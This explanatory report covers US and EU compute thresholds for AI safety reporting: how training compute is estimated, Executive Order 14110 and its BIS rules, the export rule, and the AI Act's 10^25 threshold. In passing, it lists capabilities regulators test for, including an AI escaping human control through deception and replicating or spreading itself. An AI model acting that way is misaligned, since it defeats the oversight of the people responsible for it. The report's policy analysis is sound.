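# Compute and Capability Thresholds for AI Safety Reporting in the United States and the European Union

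## What a reporting threshold is and how training compute is counted

A reporting threshold is a level, set by a law or an executive order, above which an AI developer must give the government or the public information about the safety of its models. Since 2023 the United States and the European Union have both set such thresholds, mostly based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, and the American one is ten times higher, at 10^26. The American figure first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and state laws now use the same figure.

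Regulators need a threshold because they have to specify in advance who must report. If a law covered "dangerous models" without defining them, each developer would have to guess whether it applied, and a developer with something to hide could guess in its own favour. A law that covered every model would burden university groups and start-ups with paperwork about systems that nobody has reason to fear. The threshold therefore has to be a test that developers can apply to themselves early and that exempts nearly all of them.

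*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) splits the regulator's job into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what metric identifies those models, what value of the metric marks the start of concern, and what to require of models above that value. The metric and its value form the trigger, and the duty it triggers is a separate choice. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, and the EU AI Act both used training compute as the metric but set different values and duties. The order required companies to notify the government of large training runs, report how they protected a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The AI Act requires the provider of a model above its threshold to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model,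 assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The EU threshold creates only a rebuttable presumption, which the provider may try to overturn with evidence.

### Three kinds of trigger

A compute threshold is based on how much computation was used to train a model. A capability threshold is based on what the finished model can do in tests, such as how well it breaks into computer systems. A developer-size test measures the company rather than the model, by its revenue or its spending on AI.

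Capability is closest to what regulators worry about, but it can't be tested until the model is built, and people must then agree on the test. Company size is easy to read from accounts, and using it spares small firms, but it is a poor guide to the danger of any particular model, since a rich company can train a harmless one. Training compute is specific to the model and known to the developer early, but it is only indirectly related to danger.

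Lawmakers can combine a compute threshold with other tests. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. Enacted state laws put their heavier duties on developers that pass both a compute threshold and a size test. Executive Order 14409 instead relies on a model's tested hacking ability.

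Heim and Koessler suggest, as a rule of thumb, that cruder metrics should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. They point to older laws that work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess their systemic risks. A user count is a very crude measure of harm, but it is good enough for deciding which platforms must make that assessment.

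### Operations, and operations per second

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these steps in a training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, which manufacturers quote in FLOP per second, is like the car's speed, which isn't enough on its own to work out how far the car has gone. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because technical papers often write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed.

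Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, an NVIDIA AI chip with a listed speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach the EU threshold and ten thousand to reach the American one. Developers reach these thresholds in months by running many thousands of chips at once.

The total depends on what counts as an operation. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition together as one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind the research group's public database of AI models, counts the pair as two operations, as manufacturers do when they quote chip speeds. Counting it as one would halve the total. The revoked Executive Order 14110 counted operations on whole numbers as well as floating-point ones, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations.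 This difference mattered little as of 2024, because most training used floating-point arithmetic.

### Counting from the model

The usual estimate fits on one line:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes in training. Text that the model processes twice counts twice.

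The six comes from counting the operations needed to process one token, as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) did in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* for the transformer, the standard design for language models. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so N parameters take about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, takes about twice as many operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the computer must calculate how the error depends on each layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds about 4N operations, which brings the total to about 6N per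 token.

Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a good worked example because Meta published the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, it has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US threshold of 10^26. A model with the same number of parameters would have crossed the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion training tokens and the US threshold after about 41 trillion.

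Parameters and data also trade off against each other in the formula, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. A small model can therefore use more compute than its size suggests. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists Qwen3-8B with only 8 billion parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, more than twice as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B. Its training compute comes to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below either threshold.

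The formula leaves out some operations, mainly part of the attention mechanism, by which a transformer relates each token to the others in the text. The work left out grows with the length of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because it was small for the models they studied. The effect is also modest for Llama 3.1 405B. NVIDIA puts training on one 8,192-token sequence at 2.17 × 10^16 operations, about 9 percent more per token than 6N.

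A much bigger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so N in the formula must be the number of active parameters. Both Epoch AI and *UberWeb* follow this convention. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B used only a tenth of its parameters for each token, training it on the same 15.6 trillion tokens would take 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put it below the EU line. The total parameter count of such a model is therefore nearly useless for telling whether a threshold applies. Meta chose a dense design to make training more stable, which is one reason the compute calculation for its model is so easy to follow.

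### Counting from the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = training time × number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's listed top speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs.

Llama 3.1 405B allows a check on the first method. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card covering the whole Llama 3.1 family, lists 30.84 million NVIDIA H100 chip-hours for the 405B model. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second in the relevant number format. Meta reports reaching about 400 trillion during the main phase, or roughly 41 percent utilisation.

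| Way of counting Llama 3.1 405B | Calculation | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Parameters and tokens, with attention included | 2.65 trillion per token × 15.6 trillion | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at the achieved speed | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 400 trillion | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at the listed peak speed | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 |

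The first and third rows differ by about 17 percent, which Meta does not explain. Part of the gap is the attention work in the second row, and some may be chip time lost to breakdowns, since Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone. The gap does not change the legal result, because the first three rows all fall between the EU and American thresholds. But someone who forgot to account for utilisation would get the figure in the last row and wrongly conclude that the model had passed 10^26.

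Developers can measure their own utilisation, but outsiders usually have to guess it, often along with much else. For ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI published in 2020, Epoch AI had one usable fact, "roughly 2500 V100-days" of chip time. It assumed the number format and a utilisation of 30 percent, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. When a developer publishes less than that, the error grows quickly. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three confidence classes, with error factors of 3, 10 and about 31 in either direction, and places its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 in the last class. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. With a 31-fold error in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from far below the EU threshold to well above the American one, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell from this estimate which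 rules would apply.

When even the chips used for training are unknown, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It warns against using those estimates to study whether compute predicts benchmark scores, because the estimates are calculated by assuming that the two are related.

Regulators therefore rely on the developer's own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of existing rules, found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking them. In the EU, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers use either a hardware-based or an architecture-based method, within a 30 percent margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

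### What belongs in the total

Neither method determines which computation to count. A developer first pre-trains a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tunes it on smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions or improves at particular tasks. Developers also run experiments along the way and discard them. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for what to include, although most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. Under recital 111 of the AI Act, the total includes computation from all activities meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

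Heim and Koessler opposed adding fine-tuning compute to the pre-training total. They argued that the research linking compute to performance concerned pre-training, so there was no evidence on which to base a cumulative count. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent in the large cases they knew of. Because many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same base model, a cumulative rule could also mean endless recounting. They accepted that fine-tuning and similar improvements could raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but wanted regulators to detect those gains by testing the improved model.

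The argument about size has weakened the most over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, a form of training that follows pre-training and rewards a model for good answers, now matters relatively more, as does inference compute, the operations a model performs when it runs. A count of training compute excludes inference after release, however much of it there is, which is why *Beyond Training* (2026) treats compute thresholds only as a useful pre-screen at the training stage.

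### The original case for training compute

Between 2022 and 2024, when governments were choosing what would trigger reporting, the case for using compute started from the problem that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then, someone may have stolen it. Belfield conceded that regulating specific capabilities would be more direct, but a compute threshold lets a government ask questions before training starts.

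Developers can answer them in time, because a large run ties up thousands of expensive chips for months, so companies plan it in detail and know N and D beforehand. When planning Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained small models with budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP and used the trend to choose a size for the large one. The trend pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta built. Meta also used the small runs and some older Llama models to predict the large model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The final model did slightly better than predicted.

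The claim that compute tracks ability rested on scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute. Kaplan and colleagues measured this error, called the loss, by how badly a model predicted the next token in text. They found that when model size and data were well chosen, loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, so ten times as much compute cut the loss by about 11 percent. This power law held closely across several orders of magnitude, and models with lower loss tended to perform better on practical tasks.

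According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but all three correlations are loose. Abilities can appear suddenly even when loss declines smoothly. The harm a capable model does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They themselves called compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and noted that its correlation with risk was the most disputed part of their case. Evidence since 2024 has cast further doubt on that correlation.

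Their other arguments were practical. Compute is a single number and easy to calculate. A developer can tune a model to score badly on a chosen benchmark without making it much weaker, but cutting the training compute generally weakens it, at least if the methods stay the same. Cloud companies that rent out chips could confirm how much compute a customer had used without seeing the model's design or data, though the 2026 survey suggests regulators have yet to act on this possibility.

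Compute also costs money, so it is a rough measure of a developer's means. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10^25 operations at $7 million and for 10^26 at $70 million. They assumed a rent of $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they acknowledged was optimistic. At the speed Meta achieved, the same rent gives about $125 million for the larger run. At either price, a university department is unlikely to cross the American threshold by accident. But Heim and Koessler cited an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold catches poorer developers as time passes. Better training methods, by contrast, let a developer reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a capable model can fall below the threshold.

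For these reasons, the main advocates of compute thresholds proposed a fairly limited role for them. Heim and Koessler wanted to use a threshold as a first filter, then use capability tests to determine which safeguards a model needs. Pistillo and colleagues, including Heim, called for a threshold that would trigger further scrutiny, and a way to update it.

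## October 2023 to May 2025: the first federal thresholds and their withdrawal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, so the first federal reporting thresholds for AI lasted a little under fifteen months. During that time, the Commerce Department ran one compulsory survey of AI companies, proposed two reporting rules that never took effect, and issued an export rule that it abandoned before anyone had to comply. California, New York and Illinois later wrote the order's main threshold, 10^26 operations, into their own laws.

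### A definition by capability and a test by compute

The reporting duties in section 4.2 of the order concerned "dual-use foundation models". The order's official text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data), that have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. They must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that they do, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

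The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and escaping human control through deception. A model with the underlying ability still counted even if its safeguards made it refuse such requests.

A developer can't apply that definition to a model it has yet to train. Section 4.2(b) therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to:

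- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training and internal networking faster than 100 gigabits per second

None of these conditions refers to what a model can do. The capability definition described what the government was worried about, but who had to report depended on the compute count, and the two did not always cover the same models. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations could be skilled enough at cyberattacks to meet the definition without triggering a report. A protein model with 5 billion parameters and 3.4 trillion training tokens would be too small for the definition, and protein sequences are arguably not "broad data". It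 would still fall under the interim test, which covered "any model" above the threshold, because its training would pass 10^23 operations.

The cluster test covered only the very largest sites. At the H100's listed speed of 989 trillion operations per second, a cluster would need about 100,000 of those chips to qualify. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about a month if it ran at about 40 percent of its top speed, as Meta's did when training Llama 3.1 405B. At the same rate, a company with only 25,000 H100s could train a reportable model in about four months, even though its cluster would be too small to report.

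### Where the numbers came from

Section 4.2 does not explain how 10^26 was derived. The closest thing to an official explanation came about ten months later, in a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys of defence industries. BIS wrote that the order's minimum threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use" and cited Epoch AI's tracking of large models (Federal Register, 2024).

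The 10^26 threshold was five times Belfield's estimate of GPT-4's training compute and more than two and a half times that of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released nine months after the order. It looks like a round number set just above the best existing models, so that developers would have to report the next generation but not current models. This purpose is inferred from the threshold's effect, and it doesn't explain why the White House chose 10^26 over, for example, 5 × 10^25.

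The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, again with no reason stated in section 4.2. In the preamble to its January 2025 export rule, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply protocols and troubleshooting advice that let non-experts design and produce weapons cheaply. This concern explains the interest in biology, but the size of the gap probably has more to do with specialisation. A general model learns biology as a small part of its training, while a specialist model trains almost entirely on it, so a single threshold high enough to exclude ordinary chatbots would also miss dangerous specialist models.

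The lower threshold for biological models could apply to academic groups, which the main threshold excluded almost by definition. At the chip rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^23 operations would cost roughly $70,000, or about $125,000 at the speed Meta achieved, and a university laboratory could afford either amount.

### What companies had to report

The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or "demonstrating an intent" to do so. It included the second group because the government wanted to know about training runs while they were still being planned.

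Each company had to describe its current and planned training, including how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers. It also had to state who owned and who held the model's weights, and what physical and digital security protected them. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

The third subject was red-teaming. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write testing guidelines within 270 days, and companies would then report their models' results in tests based on them. Until those guidelines existed, companies had to share the results of any tests they had already run on a model's ability to:

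- make biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use
- discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- replicate or spread itself

Companies also had to describe what they had done in response, such as changes that improved the results. But the interim clause applied only to testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested its model for biological risk had no results to send. Section 4.2(a) also gave the government no power to stop the release of a model that did badly. The legal basis for these duties helps explain why they were limited to reporting.

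### The Defense Production Act and the objections to it

Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to report to the government, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president act to ensure that American industry can meet the needs of national defence. It also allows the president to demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether industry can meet those needs. Presidents had delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which had delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

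In its proposed rule, BIS had to explain why testing a chatbot was a matter of defence production. It argued that military suppliers already used AI in aircraft, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software, that dual-use foundation models could improve all of these products, and that foreign militaries were working to adopt these models. BIS concluded that the government needed to know how many American companies could build such models, in case it had to encourage more development.

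BIS treated safety as a matter of reliability. It argued that an unpredictable model inside a weapon could cause a fatal accident, so officials needed to know how developers had trained and tested it. They also needed to know about security, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces depended on. Finally, adversaries might use the models, and test results on dangerous capabilities would help the government decide which defences to invest in.

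The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, discussed the mismatch between this law and the order's aims in a policy brief. It called the act a "Cold War–era law" for ensuring the nation's defence, and said the order arose from much broader worries, including algorithmic discrimination and job losses from AI. On this view, a president had used a law about military supply to start regulating a civilian industry.

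The objection has some force. The act allows demands for information needed to enforce or administer the act, and BIS's reasoning would cover almost any widely used technology, since armies buy nearly every kind. A permanent duty to report every quarter is also hard to call a "study". In BIS's favour, the act mentions industry studies and puts no limit on their length, and BIS was already surveying other sectors under the same provision. Its case was strongest for questions about who could build these models and with what hardware, and weaker for a question such as whether a model might copy itself, which has a much less direct link to military supply.

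The act also prohibits publishing business information collected this way unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence, so only officials would have seen the reports.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS collected its first answers through a one-off survey in January 2024, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis". BIS announced the proposed rule on September 9, 2024 in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The rule would have created a regular procedure for collecting this information.

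A developer would have emailed BIS on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October if it planned to carry out a training run above the threshold or acquire a large enough cluster within the next six months. The email would only have had to identify the activity. BIS would then have sent questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, BIS could have required a corrected version within 14 days. It could also have asked for clarification, which the developer would have had to provide within seven days. A developer with nothing new to report would have confirmed that each quarter, and could have stopped after seven consecutive confirmations.

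The questions had to cover the order's three subjects and any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. This addition would have let BIS ask about a new danger without rewriting the regulation, but companies could not have known in advance exactly what they would have to disclose.

The proposal changed several of the order's technical conditions:

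| Condition | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Proposed rule of September 2024 (never in force) |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
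| Cluster location | A single data centre | No limit |

Dropping the single-site condition would have prevented companies from avoiding the threshold by splitting their chips between neighbouring buildings. The faster networking requirement would have narrowed the rule by excluding clusters with slower connections. BIS would not have counted gains from sparsity, a hardware shortcut that skips some zeros in a calculation and can double a chip's advertised speed.

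The proposal also answered two of the counting questions that the order had left open. A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, and training would include fine-tuning as well as pre-training. But the proposal's trigger applied to a training run, while the order's applied to a model, and the proposal did not specify whether a developer had to add smaller runs together. A company that trained one model in stages could have argued that no single stage passed 10^26 operations.

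These duties would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. "Company" explicitly included universities and research centres. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 companies. It expected more companies to reach the thresholds over time, but noted that it could raise the thresholds to limit the number.

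AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November 2024, a month after comments closed (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order it was based on.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Foreign developers can rent chips from American cloud companies, so section 4.2(c) of the order placed the reporting duty on those companies. A cloud company would have to tell the Commerce Department if a foreign customer used its computers to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking.

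The order set an interim test here too, but a narrower one. The model had to require more than 10^26 operations, and the customer had to train it on a cluster fast enough to meet the 10^20 condition. A foreign customer could therefore have rented the entire site with 25,000 H100s for four months without meeting the test.

BIS published its proposed rule for carrying out this part of the order on January 29, 2024, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule described the models of concern by what they could do, such as finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets or spreading disinformation, and set no compute threshold. It left the technical conditions, possibly including an amount of pre-training compute, to later notices. BIS could then have changed the number without repeating the whole rulemaking process, but cloud companies had to comment without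 knowing which models the rule would cover.

A cloud company would have had 15 days to report a covered transaction. The report would have included the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, along with the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates of the training run, and the type of chip. It would also have described how the weights would be protected and disclosed any serious security breaches in the previous four years. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have reported to their American supplier, which would have had to pass the information on and cut off any reseller that persistently failed to comply.

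The rule would have applied when the cloud company knew of the training. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness that the training was highly probable, which officials could infer if a company had deliberately avoided finding out. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign start-up and pays partly in cloud credits. The investor must report if it has reason to believe that the start-up will use the credits to train a model of concern. In another, an ordinary training contract becomes reportable halfway through because changes to the training give the American company reason to expect a more dangerous model.

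The legal basis for these reports was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. A company that broke the rule could be fined $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A person who broke it wilfully could face up to 20 years in prison.

*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (i2Coalition, 2024), from a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, responded that cloud companies should be able to rely on what customers certify about their models. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it may know nothing about the customer's security procedures or past breaches. However, the rule was meant to find foreign customers who might misuse AI for hacking, and those customers have the most reason to sign a false certificate.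 A workable version might have used the cloud company's records for the amount of compute and relied on the customer's word for the rest.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* also still listed this rule as only a proposal in March 2025. The rule's general requirement to check foreign customers' identities came from an order that Trump had signed in January 2021, but the reports on AI training depended on Biden's order.

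### The export rule of January 2025

On January 13, 2025, one week before Biden left office, BIS used the 10^26 threshold to impose a much heavier duty. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced AI models. Companies had until May 15 to comply (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025).

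Under the now-abandoned rule, a company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a covered model to any other country, unless an exception applied. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the rule covered closed-weight models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS would have refused licences by default, except for exports to 18 favoured places, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The revoked order had asked developers to describe how they guarded their weights, but the export rule would have stopped many of them from moving the weights abroad at all.

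In practice, the threshold could rise above 10^26 operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most compute-intensive model with published weights. If someone had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models below that figure would have become exempt. BIS also exempted closed models that companies built from a published one, provided the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher.

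The exemption was a sensible way to avoid controlling what anyone could already download, but it assumed that training compute was a fair way to compare how powerful models were. A closed model that was more capable than the downloadable ones but trained with less compute would have been wrongly exempted.

The control also applied to model weights produced outside the United States in facilities that use controlled American chips, wherever the weights were going, according to the copy of the regulation in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Cloud companies that helped train a covered model for a customer based outside the favoured countries were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it. Companies with special permission to run data centres abroad would have had to report every advanced chip in each facility twice a year.

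As with the reporting rules, few if any existing models reached the threshold. WilmerHale reports that BIS did not believe any existing model met the conditions, though it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. The exemption for weaker models was probably not the reason, because the largest open model discussed so far, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with well under 10^26 operations. If BIS was right, no closed model passed the threshold while the revoked order was in force, and the only developers with models to report were those planning or carrying out training runs above it.

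### Revocation, and what the government had collected

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office through an order entitled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service's guide to Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI. A presidential notice in the Federal Register in March 2025 confirms the revocation. Biden had created the federal thresholds by executive order, so Trump could remove them the same way, without a vote in Congress.

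The export rule stayed in place for another four months because BIS had issued it under export control law, and AGORA's copy does not list Executive Order 14110 among its legal authorities. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS promised a formal notice of withdrawal and, later, a replacement.

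The government obtained some reports before the thresholds were withdrawn. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. That September, it said in the Federal Register that it had collected information on the subjects listed in the order, and it intended the quarterly reports to update those answers. BIS did not name the companies or say how many had replied. Their answers remained confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything from the survey that the companies had not already made public.

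## December 2023 to August 2024: the EU AI Act and its presumption of systemic risk

The EU's threshold has outlasted the first American one partly because it is in a statute, which no single official can revoke. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted the AI Act on June 13, 2024, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The Act came into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2, 2025. Its first draft had no compute threshold and no duties specific to general-purpose models.

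### From AI systems to AI models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The proposal classified AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for high-risk ones, and required transparency for some others. The Commission expected no more than 5 to 15 percent of applications to be high-risk.

Under this scheme, the company that built a high-risk system was responsible for it, and suppliers of pre-trained models only had to cooperate. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis from a research group in Grenoble, explains that the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers. The Commission assumed that the company building the system would get any information it needed from its supplier.

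Regulating each product separately works less well when thousands of products depend on the same model. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), the law professor Philipp Hacker argued that correcting a fault in every product costs far more than correcting it once in the model, so the model's developer should bear the duty.

The Council moved towards this view slowly. In 2021 its Slovenian presidency proposed excluding general-purpose AI from the Act. The French presidency then proposed extending some of the high-risk duties to it, and the Council adopted a version of that approach on December 6, 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under the Council's version, however, a provider could have avoided the duties by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms of service.

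Parliament's later position, adopted on June 14, 2023, went further. It would have required developers of all foundation models to work with independent experts to find and reduce foreseeable risks, including risks to people's health and rights, the environment, and democracy. Developers of small models would have had the same basic duties as developers of the most powerful ones.

### The dispute over two tiers

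Spain, which chaired the Council in late 2023, tried to reconcile the two positions. On October 17 it circulated a paper of possible compromises, Euractiv reported. The plan had three tiers, according to a statement by the AI company Nyonic (2024). All foundation models would have transparency duties, "very capable" ones would have more, and some widely used general-purpose systems would have their own rules. Computing power would determine which models were very capable.

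A deal looked close after the negotiators met on October 24. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), Parliament gave up its demand for uniform rules, and the stricter duties would have fallen mainly on leading providers, most of them from outside Europe. But DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) reports that talks broke down on November 10, when larger member states tried to withdraw this approach.

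France and Germany wanted the law to address the risks of AI systems rather than those of the models inside them, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. They and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models, according to Digital Watch's *Spanish EU Presidency concludes AI Act technical work ahead of December 'trilogue'*. Another meeting on November 27 ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

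The three governments could point out that a model usually causes harm only once someone puts it to use, and that the original proposal already regulated dangerous uses. But someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them legally, can use the model for dangerous purposes that no product rule covers.

Companies lobbied heavily over the rules. Some large American developers had already accepted the idea of a compute threshold. In a May 2023 paper cited by Pistillo and colleagues, Microsoft suggested that such a threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for defining which models to regulate. OpenAI had proposed that governance of superintelligence start with a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute.

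Part of the debate in Europe was about whether regulation would price European companies out of the market. Hacker cited an estimate by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that compliance would add about 1 percent to the development cost of models trained with around 10^24 operations, and concluded that Mistral of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany could afford basic safety measures. The estimate partly addresses the concern, but it doesn't cover the cost of delay or legal uncertainty.

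The final round of talks began on December 6. IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation* reports that negotiators needed more than 22 hours to agree on the rules for AI models. By December 7 they had a compromise with a threshold of 10^25 operations and an annex of other criteria, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). They reached political agreement on the whole Act on December 8.

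The result was two tiers, with basic duties for general-purpose models and extra safety duties for those with systemic risk. Spain's separate tier for widely used systems disappeared, but a large number of users could still move a model into the upper tier. As a limited concession to supporters of self-regulation, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the law.

### Why 10^25 and not 10^26

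According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations. The highest matched the threshold in Biden's order, which came out during the talks, and an example in a widely read research paper from July 2023.

TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that the Commission called 10^25 an initial threshold and planned to combine it with other benchmarks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* states that the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models. The Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, well above the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for chip rental alone.

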